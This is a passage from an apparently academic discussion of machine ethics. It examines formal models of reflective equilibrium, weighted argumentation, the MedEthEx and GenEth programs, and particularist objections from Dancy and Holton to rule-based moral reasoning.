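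Baldi and colleagues then give the risk a weight of 7 and the patient's reluctance a weight of 9. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, so the argument for giving the medicine has strength 7 and the argument against has strength 9. Both attacks have strength 7 because each uses both facts.

The user can also set an "inconsistency budget", which lets the program ignore attacks up to a certain strength. With a budget of 7, the program can accept both principles at once, but it then supports both giving the medicine and not giving it, rather than a compromise between the two. The budget needed to accept both principles measures how strong a conflict the user would have to tolerate to keep them.

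The system slightly favours not giving the medicine, because 9 is more than 7. That comparison has the same problem as MedEthEx's scores, since no common unit relates a patient's reluctance to the danger she is in. The result also depends on which risk figure is used. The patient is severely ill, at 9 out of 10, and her mental capacity is badly reduced, at 8 out of 10. When Baldi and colleagues introduce the tool that estimates risk, those ratings produce a risk of 0.95, but they assume 0.7 in the weighted example. With the higher figure, the argument for giving the medicine would have strength 9.5 and would win.

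The patient's reduced capacity also counts only as a source of risk. It does not weaken her refusal, which keeps its weight of 9 because she is very reluctant. A bioethicist would normally ask how autonomous the refusal was before asking how strongly she felt about it, and under MedEthEx's rule, the worker should have tried again. The system could take autonomy into account if someone wrote a rule for it.

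Baldi and colleagues want the program to lay out the conflict for a human operator, who may override its suggestion. This division of labour is sensible, but people also have to make moral judgements before the program runs. They choose which facts to record, write the defaults or rules, and supply the priorities, the weights or the decisions in open cases. For Pickard-Cambridge's promise to replace the string on a friend's violin, we can easily write in default logic that the promise is excluded if illness means the friend can never play again. But we would first have to notice that the illness matters to the promise, and none of these logics would help us do that.

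## Reflective equilibrium as a step-by-step procedure

A default logic can determine what follows from a set of reasons and priorities, but someone has to write these down first and correct them if they are wrong. Reflective equilibrium is a method for making such corrections. Beisbart and colleagues turned it into a procedure that a computer can carry out. Their program simulates an agent who adjusts her principles and judgements to fit each other. Unlike the programs described so far, it can drop a judgement without being instructed to.

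### Commitments, theories and three scores

The model starts with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about some topic together with their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, which can be general or particular. She may have no view on some sentences. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still contradict each other through what follows from them.

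Her theory is another set of sentences from the pool. These sentences are called principles, and any sentence in the pool can be one. Unlike her commitments, her theory has to be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

The main example in the article has seven sentences with no subject matter, only links between them. It is easier to follow with some content, so suppose that the sentences are about caring for patients:

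| Sentence | Possible meaning | Links |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Do whatever a competent patient decides about her own care | |
| s2 | Do whatever is best for the patient's health | |
| s3 | Let a competent patient leave a study that makes no difference to her health | follows from s1 |
| s4 | Accept a competent patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic | follows from s1; s2 implies the opposite |
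| s5 | Give a competent patient a painkiller that she wants and that will do her good | follows from s1 and from s2 |
| s6 | Operate on a competent patient against her will if it would improve her health | follows from s2; s1 implies the opposite |
| s7 | Treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows | follows from s2 |

Because s1 and s2 conflict over s4 and s6, each implies that the other is false.

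The model gives the agent's position three scores, each calculated as *G*(*x*) = 1 − *x*², where *x* is 0 for a perfect result.

- **Account** measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that it leaves out, and 0.3 for each sentence in its content on which the agent has no view. To get *x*, the program divides the total penalty by the number of sentences, which is seven here.
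- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. For this score, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the content.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of her original position the agent has kept. The penalty is 1 for each initial commitment that she drops or reverses. New commitments cost nothing. The program again divides the total by seven.

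Because the formula squares *x*, the first penalty point lowers a score by 1/49, the second by a further 3/49 and the third by a further 5/49. One more mismatch therefore lowers the score more when the fit is already poor than when it is good.

The overall score is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

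The agent begins with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest *Z*. Then she keeps that theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest *Z*. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, and the resulting position is called a fixed point. If several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

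The procedure always ends. The agent changes her position only if this raises *Z*, so she can never return to an earlier position, and there are only finitely many positions to try.

### A doctor who contradicts herself

In the article's case B, the agent starts with the commitments s2, s3, s4 and s5. On the medical reading, she is a doctor who thinks she should always do what is best for a patient's health, but also that she should accept a competent patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic. These commitments contradict each other. Beisbart and colleagues report her final position, and readers can calculate the scores from their formulas.

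She first looks for a theory. The content of s1 consists of s1, s3, s4 and s5 and the negations of s2 and s6. It matches her commitments on s3, s4 and s5 but contradicts her commitment on s2, which adds a penalty of 1. It also includes two sentences on which she has no view, and each adds 0.3. The total penalty is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948. The other two scores are 1 because the theory has only one principle and she has not changed any commitments yet. This gives a *Z* of about 0.982.

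The rival theory, s2, leaves out s3, contradicts s4 and adds three sentences on which she has no view. Its penalty is 2.9 and its *Z* is only about 0.940, so she adopts s1.

She then reconsiders her commitments. She could accept the rest of what s1 implies but keep s2. Her theory would contradict one commitment, and *Z* would be 1 − 0.35/49, or about 0.993. Or she could accept everything that s1 implies, including that s2 is false. Account would be perfect, but she would lose a point of faithfulness, and *Z* would be 1 − 0.10/49, or about 0.998. She therefore gives up s2, after which neither step changes anything.

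She could not have done better by building her views around s2. If she had accepted everything that follows from it, she would have lost both s3 and s4, and the best possible *Z* would have been 1 − 0.10 × 4/49, or about 0.992.

The doctor has given up a general principle because a rival principle fits her other judgements better, as the method is supposed to allow. But she did so by counting commitments, and the model does not record how firmly she holds each one, so her belief in s2 counts for no more than her view about the painkiller. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that weights for commitments would be easy to add.

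The fixed sentence pool is harder to overcome. Under MedEthEx's rule, the right response to a refusal depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. None of the seven sentences mentions this, so the doctor could not find that rule, however long the program ran.

### How often it works

A position is a global optimum if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher *Z*. A global optimum is also a full equilibrium if its commitments are exactly the same as the theory's content. The doctor's final position is both.

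A fixed point may not be the global optimum, because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, but not both. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments. The agent searches only one of these lists at a time, but finding the global optimum requires comparing about 2.5 million combinations.

Beisbart and colleagues tested the procedure on the seven-sentence example in two sets of 500 simulations. When they varied the initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibria, so about 71% of the simulations ended in full equilibrium. When they used the four starting positions from their article and varied the weights, 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full equilibria, or about 57% overall.

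These results depend on the set-up. Freivogel varied the links between the sentences as well as the starting points and the weights, and only 11.5% of his fixed points were full equilibria. The gap is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because he followed every branch when options tied and counted each end point separately.

The relative weights of account and faithfulness explain much of the variation. On average, 74% of the globally optimal fixed points were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% otherwise. An agent who gives faithfulness more weight would rather keep an old commitment that her theory contradicts than give it up.

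*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the original model with three variants over a wide range of settings. The behaviour of all four depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and Freivogel and Cacean could not draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform. They sensibly recommend choosing a model to suit the context, but this requires some independent idea of what a good result looks like.

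Freivogel and Cacean also discuss replacements for the systematicity score. The original formula gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, even if that principle implies only itself.

Another obstacle is the number of possible sets of commitments. The agent can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, so every additional sentence triples that number. With 20 sentences there are about 3.5 billion sets, and a serious moral theory would need far more than 20 sentences. Beisbart and colleagues suggest letting the agent change only one commitment at a time, which is also closer to how people revise their views.

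### Whether people would end up agreeing

Even a single agent can reach more than one equilibrium. In case C, the agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. The theory made up of s1 and s7 ties with the theory made up of s2 and s3 for the best score, about 0.970. If the program picks s2 and s3, the agent accepts their content and so gives up s4, which raises *Z* to 0.987. In her theory, s3 now supports only itself, so she drops it from the theory (*Z* = 0.991) and then from her commitments (0.992). Her final theory is that doctors should do whatever is best for the patient's health.

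If the program had picked the other pair, she would have ended up with s1, the theory that doctors should do whatever a competent patient decides, and her score would have been the same. So two doctors who start with identical views and follow the procedure correctly can finish with opposite principles.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to study whole communities. Their agents consider one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments, and each case is a list of yes-or-no features. When an agent's rule conflicts with its intuition about a case, it can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case must match the rule.

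Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent reaches an equilibrium of her own, but communities still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. Sharing an initial rule, intuitions or a strategy for handling conflicts limited how far agents diverged, but they could disagree even when they had much of this in common.

The agents in that model do not communicate with each other. In their introduction to a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a later study in which Baumgaertner and Lassiter let agents share their verdicts. Each verdict then served as a precedent for other agents, and groups that communicated more were more likely to converge. This makes agreement look achievable, but such agreement is weaker evidence that the shared view is right than independent agreement would be, because the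 agents were partly following each other.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model of Beisbart and colleagues to study this question. Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarise the results as follows. A single agent fairly often reaches a unique outcome, but agents with different starting points seldom reach the same one. Their final views are still closer together than their initial views, and less often incompatible. Far fewer positions can be equilibria than can be starting points, so the method does not justify just anything. Freivogel concludes that several views can be justified at once.

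If he is right, matching an ethicist's verdicts is an uncertain test of a machine. A machine could apply the method without error, reach a different equilibrium from the ethicist's, and fail the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test.

The philosopher Folke Tersman proposes reducing disagreement at the start. On his view, if people equally well placed to judge disagree with us about something, our judgement about it is not a considered judgement and we should not use it as input. This resembles the Andersons' policy of keeping machines away from questions on which ethicists disagree. Tersman accepts the drawback that fewer judgements rule out fewer theories.

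### Coherence networks and probabilities

Earlier computer models treated reflective equilibrium as a search for coherence. The philosopher Paul Thagard represented claims as units in a network, with excitatory links between claims that support each other and inhibitory links between claims that conflict. The program repeatedly updates each unit's activation, so accepting one claim strengthens the claims that support it and weakens those that conflict with it. In 2017 Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker published a similar coherence-driven model for ethical decisions.

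METHAD also updates a network until it settles, but its training keeps the ethicists' verdicts fixed. In a coherence network, a verdict can be a unit like any other, so the network can reject it if it conflicts with enough other claims.

Beisbart and colleagues object that these models do not compare a person's commitments with a separate theory, and so miss the central idea of reflective equilibrium. Freivogel makes the same criticism of Thagard. Both are defending a rival model, and the criticism is not decisive, because a network can include principles among its claims. But a separate theory is an advantage for anyone who wants to know what principles a machine is following, because we can read them directly from the formal model, whereas a network's final state only lists which claims it accepts. Beisbart and Brun also point out that Thagard uses "coherence" in a wide sense that covers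 some of the virtues they treat separately.

Finnur Dellsén's probabilistic version (2024) describes the state of equilibrium but does not specify how to reach it. Brun, Betz and Beisbart explain that it starts with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. An agent is in equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that her credences support best. A theory is comprehensive if it answers every question that matters in the context.

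Credences capture how strongly a person holds a view, which is missing from the model of Beisbart and colleagues. But the definition can have an odd result. Suppose an agent gives three rival theories probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first implies that doctors should accept a certain refusal, and the other two imply the opposite. She accepts the first theory and so its verdict, although she thinks the verdict is 60% likely to be wrong. This is less strange if accepting a claim just means using it as a premise for now, but a doctor who has to act might want to follow the more probable verdict.

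### Conservatism, vagueness and intuition

Whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as Brandt complained, depends on the weights, according to Beisbart and colleagues. Their case D is a good illustration. The agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s7 and the negation of s6. Nothing here is inconsistent, and s1 implies all of it except s7, the commitment to treat unconscious patients whose wishes nobody knows. Once she has accepted the rest of s1's content, she can do one of three things about s7:

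- make it a second principle, which lowers *Z* by 0.55/49;
- keep it as a commitment that her theory does not explain, which lowers *Z* by 0.35/49;
- drop it, which lowers *Z* by 0.10/49.

Dropping the judgement involves the smallest loss, so she no longer has a view on whether to treat such patients, simply because her theory is neater without one. Most people would say she has given up a sound judgement for a bad reason, and few would say she has been too conservative.

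Other weights give other results. Freivogel also selected 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness as a promising combination. With these weights, adopting a second principle scores best, and she keeps s7. For contrast, he selected 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 because these weights rarely lead to full equilibrium. With them, the doctor in case B adopts s1 but never gives up s2, so she still contradicts herself.

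One version of the objection holds whatever the weights are. Suppose a doctor starts out accepting s2 and everything that follows from it, including that she should operate on competent patients against their will. Her position is already perfectly coherent, with all three scores at 1, so the procedure changes nothing.

Beisbart and Brun answer such objections by appealing to wide reflective equilibrium. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of black makes red more likely at roulette. A person's principles and judgements about gambling might fit together perfectly and still contain the fallacy, but if she accepts probability theory, they would conflict with it. The formal model can include a background theory as a fixed set of sentences that the agent may not contradict. If that theory implied that nobody may operate on competent people against their will,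 s2 would no longer be a permissible theory and the doctor would have to change her mind.

The reply works only for people who accept a suitable background theory. Beisbart and Brun think it unreasonable to ask for more, since no method of justification can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They also argue that a method has to respect some of a person's original commitments, or she could reach equilibrium by picking any theory and believing whatever it implies. Without that requirement she might also change the subject. If she ended up denying that promises have any force, for instance, she would hardly have a theory of promising. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a machine using it will still depend on the quality of what people put in.

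The model counters the charge of vagueness, since a computer could not run a mere metaphor. But someone still has to choose the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider three possibilities: that the method requires particular weights, that the right weights depend on the topic, or that each agent may choose her own. They note that the last option would make the method seem arbitrary. An observer could explain many changes of mind by picking suitable weights afterwards, so much of the old vagueness would return in the choice of weights. The model would still be an improvement, because anyone can work out what a given choice leads to.

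Freivogel discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument, which applies a theorem from economics to the choice between theories. If we can only rank theories on each virtue, such as simplicity or fit, then no rule for combining the rankings meets all four of the conditions that seem reasonable. Some philosophers reject one of the conditions. Freivogel instead measures the virtues, which the model does by counting sentences. Counting provides a natural zero and a common unit, which MedEthEx's scales for harm and autonomy lacked. But the count depends on how someone has written the sentence pool. A conviction that appears as two sentences counts twice, just as the cancer patient's lost months counted as both a harm and a missed benefit.

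Critics also object that the method relies on moral intuitions, which may come from prejudice or upbringing. Rawls answered by admitting only considered judgements. Others think we can start with whatever we believe. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called intuitions "simply opinions" and said the same of philosophical theories. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter and can still lead to reasonable commitments.

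Beisbart and Brun think the method does not need to mention intuitions. A person's commitments may also come from perception, memory or earlier reasoning, and she may leave an intuition out of her commitments because she considers it false. She should use background theories about where her commitments came from to decide which ones to trust. For example, if she learns that people form a certain kind of judgement mostly out of disgust, she might give such judgements less weight.

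They add that some of her final commitments must be credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest, since coherence can strengthen credibility but not create it. The formal model does not represent this independent credibility, so it treats a judgement based on long experience and a passing prejudice in the same way, as one sentence each. In the Andersons' programs, any such credibility comes from the ethicists who provide the verdicts.

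### Whether MedEthEx and GenEth used the method

The Andersons called their approach reflective equilibrium, but by the standard of the formal model, MedEthEx does only half of what the method requires, because its learning step changes the rule but never a verdict. In the model's terms, the rule must fit the training cases perfectly and faithfulness stays at 1 throughout, much as in Rawls's explication of 1951.

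MedEthEx differs most clearly from the formal model when a principle accounts for only one judgement. In the model's case D, the agent drops both the principle and the judgement. MedEthEx needs its fourth clause only for the facial surgery case, but it keeps the clause because it has no way to assess whether the verdict justifies it.

MedEthEx was probably right in that instance, since the verdict seems sound. More revision isn't always better. For example, no fixed weights fit all four of the ethicists' verdicts, but some fit the other three if we drop either the antibiotic or the chemotherapy verdict. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy work without the antibiotic verdict, and weights of 0.1, 1 and 1.8 work without the chemotherapy verdict. A program designed to favor simplicity strongly enough could therefore have kept the weighted sum and dropped one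 of these verdicts, but since suitable weights exist either way, it would have needed another reason to choose which one. Anderson and colleagues kept both verdicts and changed the form of the theory. Reflective equilibrium allows that choice, but the designers made it before the program learned anything.

GenEth comes closer, because the ethicist can change a verdict when the program reports a contradiction, so together they can revise both the principle and the verdicts. In the Andersons' example about medication reminders, however, she resolved both contradictions by changing the description of the cases and never withdrew a verdict. GenEth also does not flag a verdict that is merely awkward, and if an extra clause will accommodate the verdict, the program adds the clause.

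GenEth is more flexible than the formal model in one respect. The ethicist can introduce a new feature halfway through, as she did when a patient failed to respond to the robot, whereas the formal model's sentence pool never changes. People often revise their moral views because they notice something they had overlooked, and a program with a fixed list of sentences can't do that.

MedEthEx did not use reflective equilibrium. An ethicist can use GenEth to carry out the method, but only in its narrow version, because the program contains no background theories.

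## The particularist objection that reasons change from case to case

Once an ethicist has added a feature to GenEth, that feature counts in the same direction in every case. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that reasons work this way. If he is right, adding more features will not be enough, because a feature that favours one act may count against another.

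### Dancy's argument from holism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy starts his argument with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It no longer gives you any reason to believe the thing is red, not even one that the drug outweighs.

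Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it may count in favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a more everyday example. The fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way.

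These examples support holism about reasons, but Dancy needs two more steps to reach particularism. The first is that moral reasons work like other reasons. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be odd if those followed a different logic. The second is that a moral principle picks out a feature that makes the same difference in every case. If reasons in general don't need to make the same difference every time, moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Dancy accepts that a few features may happen never to vary, but he thinks morality doesn't need them.

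Ross agreed with much of this, but he held that a promise always gives us a reason to keep it, even when something else outweighs that reason. Dancy offers counterexamples. If you have promised not to keep your next three promises, the fact that you promised to do something may be a reason not to do it. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but the torture removes the reason to do it.

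Defenders of Ross can insist that the reason is still there but very weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers this reply using the example of a card player who bluffs. On one view, the lie still counts against bluffing, but the harmless fun outweighs it. Particularists answer that this assumes what it needs to prove. Ross's theory suggests a way to check, since an outweighed duty still leaves something owed. The man who missed his appointment owes his friend an apology, but a player who bluffs owes the other players nothing, so the lie seems not to count at all.

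That still doesn't refute Ross, because he derived the duty not to lie from an implicit promise that card players don't make. Crisp (2007) generalises this reply in *Ethics without reasons?*, objecting that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. He thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Dancy's example of the three promises directly challenges one of Ross's basic duties, but it is contrived, and a defender of Ross could say that the first promise was never valid.

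Dancy's question about evidence is harder to answer. Ross thought that a person who sees that a promise matters in one case can tell at once that promises matter in every case. Defining a relevant feature as one that would settle the matter if it were the only relevant feature doesn't justify this inference because, as Dancy points out, any feature meets that definition. He also compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution by asking what would have happened with nobody else on the pitch. MedEthEx and GenEth generalize from a few cases to all cases, as Ross did, because of the form of their rules.

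### Why a lower bound cannot reverse

GenEth's clauses set only lower bounds on duty differentials. An act that is preferable to another remains so if it scores better on any duty, because raising a differential cannot take it below a bound. The other act cannot become preferable as a result, because its differentials fall. A better score may therefore help an act or make no difference, but it cannot count against the act. With enough clauses, lower bounds can express any pattern of verdicts on differentials that meets this condition, so the only patterns they exclude are reversals, in which a better score does count against an act.

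An invented example shows what happens when a feature does reverse. A care robot has duties to tell the truth and to make life enjoyable. When a resident asks whether he has taken his tablets, the robot should tell him the truth. Later they play cards and he asks whether it has an ace, and it should bluff because that makes the game more fun. GenEth could fit both verdicts with a clause that lets enjoyment outweigh truth, but that clause would also let the robot tell an amusing lie about the tablets. When the ethicist rules that out, the amusing lie and the bluff have the same scores but opposite verdicts, which GenEth reports as a contradiction.

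Adding a feature that records that a game is in progress doesn't fix the rule, because the game is in progress whichever act the robot chooses. Both acts get the same score on that feature, so the differential is always zero. A fact about the situation can affect the rule only by changing how the acts score. The ethicist therefore has to describe the acts differently, for example by replacing "says something false" with "misleads someone who is relying on the truth". The table gives the differentials for the right act before and after this change.

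| Case | Right act | Saying what is true | Not misleading someone | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, plain lie possible | tell the truth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Card game | bluff | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tablets, amusing lie possible | tell the truth | 2 | 1 | −1 |

With the new feature, two clauses fit all three cases. An act is preferable if its differential for not misleading is at least 1, or if that differential is at least 0 and its differential for enjoyment is at least 1. An ethicist can remove any reversal in a finite set of cases by adding features. If she finds no better one, she can split falsehoods into two features, those told in games and all others, that count in opposite directions.

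This answers Dancy's objection as far as verdicts go, but the rule still depends on the ethicist's judgement. To score a bluff as 0, she must already have decided that card players don't rely on each other's word. The rule no longer has to account for the reversal because she did so when she described the case.

Dancy has a further reply to generalists who lengthen their principles by adding exceptions, for example by saying that a promise always counts as a reason unless it was a promise to do something immoral or was made under duress. He calls the absence of duress an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason to keep it. He thinks the lengthened description guarantees only that it contains a reason.

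That objection applies to some redescriptions better than to others. The resident's reliance on the robot seems to be part of what makes lying to him wrong, so the new feature may identify the reason more accurately than the old one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp made a similar argument in an earlier paper. He argued that lying counts against an act only when it is dishonest, so dishonesty is the constant reason behind a variable one. Particularists reply that a spy can be too honest. Even if Crisp is right, someone has to make the moral judgement of which lies are dishonest and give it to the program.

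### The cost of letting reasons vary

Holism alone does not make moral judgement impossible to compute. A programmer could drop the lower bounds and store a separate verdict for every possible pair of acts. Such a table can contain any pattern of verdicts, however often a feature switches between counting for an act and counting against it.

The difficulty is that someone has to judge too many pairs of profiles. With seven duties at five levels each, an act can have 5⁷ = 78,125 different profiles, which gives 78,125², or about 6.1 billion, ordered pairs. A yes-or-no answer for every pair would fit in less than a gigabyte. But even if each comparison settles a pair in both orders, an ethicist who made one comparison a minute would need about 5,800 years without a break. Every additional duty multiplies the number of pairs by 25. If only the differentials mattered, there would be 9⁷, or about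 4.8 million, combinations, which is still far too many to ask about.

A table also provides no way to learn from examples. MedEthEx had verdicts on four of its 18 cases. If greater harm or lost benefit never favours accepting a refusal, and full autonomy never favours trying again, there are only three ways to fill in the other 14. One is MedEthEx's own rule, another treats harm and lost benefit equally, and under the third, harm without any lost benefit never justifies trying again. If any feature could reverse anywhere, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways, and the four verdicts would not favour any of them. Learning from the verdicts therefore depends mostly on the assumption that better scores never count against an action.

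Most examples of holism, however, are much more orderly than an arbitrary table. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Richard Holton gives the example of a worm compost heap. Adding alkaline material helps the heap if it is too acid and harms it if it is already alkaline. The material's effect depends on the state of the heap, but a gardener can still state the principle in a sentence that mentions both.

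Moral theories can also specify when a fact counts as a reason. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when that happiness is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replied in 2004 that principles may be compatible with holism, but would then be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness just is pleasure free of malice, for instance, it is no accident that malicious pleasures don't count.

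A programmer will not have verdicts on all the cases her program will face, and an accidental pattern gives her little reason to trust the program on the rest, though she might not mind the accident if the pattern held there too. Dancy's reply therefore matters to her, but only if he is right that the pattern has no explanation.

### Finite rules with variable reasons

Horty's article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) applies default logic to Dancy's step from holism to extreme particularism. Because one default can exclude another, Dancy's drug example needs only four defaults:

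- *Look*: it looks red → it is red
- *Swap*: it looks red → it is blue
- *Sober*: (always) → *Swap* is out
- *Drug*: you took the drug → *Look* and *Sober* are both out

If you haven't taken the drug, *Sober* excludes *Swap*, and the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is red. If you have taken it, *Drug* excludes *Look* and *Sober*, so *Swap* can apply, and the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Four general rules therefore produce a complete reversal without redescribing anything. The drug itself is not part of the reason to believe the thing is blue, so this version also preserves Dancy's distinction between a reason and an enabling condition.

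This is a good answer to the argument from holism. Schroeder, in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, goes further, arguing that normative claims are holistic because they are general, not because they resist generalisation. But someone still has to write every default that excludes another, and Dancy could say that the list will never be complete.

Garrett Cullity, the other contributor to the 2002 symposium, suggests where some of those exceptions come from. He accepts a modest form of particularism and calls considerations such as enjoyment, need and promises presumptive reasons, which count unless something undermines them. Often another presumptive reason explains why they are undermined. For example, people's needs are a presumptive reason to help them. Malice opposes that reason, so it undermines the value of malicious enjoyment. Similarly, there is no reason to be truthful to a murderer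 who asks where his victim is, because his purpose is contrary to norms that a good person recognises.

If Cullity is right, many exceptions to a short list of reasons follow from the list itself, and a program could apply a general default of disregarding any reason that serves a purpose another default condemns. The program would still need to recognise that the man at the door is a murderer and that someone's enjoyment is malicious. Cullity calls his account only a start and does not claim that his list is complete.

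Dancy has also used the idea that some features count by default. On this view, pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, and when it is bad, no further explanation is needed. This lets a particularist say why pain matters more often than the colour of someone's shoelaces, although either could be a reason in some context. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of drawing this distinction either are implausible or fail to stop particularism from treating all features as morally on a par. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, objects that default reasons give particularism no special support. If they rest on claims about what is normal, how general they are depends on how the world happens to be.

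### Whether the list of relevant features ends

Holton defines a stronger form of particularism as the claim that no finite set of finite principles, together with a full non-moral description of an act, entails all and only the true moral verdicts. The restriction to finite sets and principles matters because nearly everyone on both sides accepts supervenience, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Given supervenience, an infinite list of every possible act and its correct verdict would capture ethics perfectly. Holton adds that the problem is just as serious if the list is finite but too long for anyone to survey.

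The main argument for this claim is that someone can always think of a further fact that overturns the verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), who oppose particularism, illustrate this in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. An act breaks a promise, so it seems wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and it seems right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and it seems wrong again.

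However, an endless series of exceptions does not require an endless list of principles. "Keep your promise unless more people will survive if you break it" handles every step of that example, and would do so however many times further facts about deaths reversed the verdict. To show that no finite list is enough, particularists need exceptions of ever new *kinds*. The Andersons' example about medication reminders is suggestive, since four cases led the ethicist to enter four features, but nobody can tell from four cases, or even four hundred, whether new features will eventually stop appearing.

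Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern in right acts because people learn the word "right". There are infinitely many possible right acts, so nobody can learn them one at a time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they conclude that right acts have something in common that learners pick up from a limited number of examples. A statement connecting that common element with rightness would be a moral principle, even if nobody has written it down.

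Dancy replies that people can learn a word without finding a property shared by everything it covers. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. A learner picks up a prototype, or typical example, and counts something as a bird if it has enough of the prototype's properties. Dancy thinks we may learn "right" in the same way.

This may rescue particularism, but it is not much of an obstacle for a programmer. A program can easily store a list of typical properties and check whether a new case has enough of them. The simplest such check is a weighted sum with a cut-off, in which each property always counts the same way. Dancy would have to say that which similarities matter also changes from case to case. People would then need some other way to tell which ones matter, which the prototype would not explain.

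Philosophers disagree about whether right acts share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, finds no compelling argument that they do and considers it a live option that they don't. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that factors not specific to evaluation can explain why moral terms seem to lack such a pattern. If so, moral words may be no harder for a computer than other words that resist definition.

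### Holton's "that's it" clause

Holton accepts that no finite list of principles captures ethics, but thinks that a finite argument from true principles can justify each correct verdict. This position, which he calls principled particularism, faces a logical problem, because adding a premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. If "this is a killing, and killing is wrong" proves that an act is wrong, adding "it was in self-defence" cannot make the proof invalid.

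Holton solves this by adding a clause both to the principle and to the premises:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you should not do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you should not do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle and set of facts supersedes the ones in the argument. One principle supersedes another if it applies to a more specific description and gives an incompatible verdict. If the killing was in self-defence, the premise on the third line is false. The argument is still valid, but it proves nothing about this act.

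The philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that someone could apparently supersede any argument by adding an irrelevant truth, such as "grass is green", to a correct principle. Holton answers that a moral principle must not contain unnecessary clauses, though he admits that the details are not obvious. He adds that other theories need a clause like his. A utilitarian who has added up the pleasures and pains that an act causes must also assume that there are no others.

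Every program in machine ethics relies on something like "that's it". One version in computer science is the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats whatever it cannot establish as false. When MedEthEx advises a doctor to accept a fully autonomous refusal of an antibiotic, it assumes that harm, benefit and autonomy are all that matter. That assumption is false if the infection could spread to other people, but the program has no input for that risk. Holton admits that his principles are of little help in finding the right verdict, because nobody can be sure which ones to start from. They can justify a program's advice only after someone has checked that the program left nothing out.

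### Practical wisdom and judging from case to case

McKeever and Ridge think that moral knowledge requires more order than Holton allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first argue that knowing what to do in a particular case presupposes default principles, which say that some feature is a reason unless something interferes. They then argue that practical wisdom requires more, because a wise person can judge reliably across a full range of new situations. They think this is possible only if a finite number of features can be reasons and a finite number of other features affect them in regular ways. The wise person must then have at least an implicit grasp of principles that include all the exceptions.

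Critics doubt that anyone is wise enough to judge well in every case. People may judge well in a wide range of circumstances and still fail in completely unfamiliar ones, and they may know something without being able to rule out everything that could have defeated that knowledge. These objections seem right, but they also make the programmer's task smaller, because if even the best human judges are reliable only over a limited range, a machine doesn't need to match them outside it.

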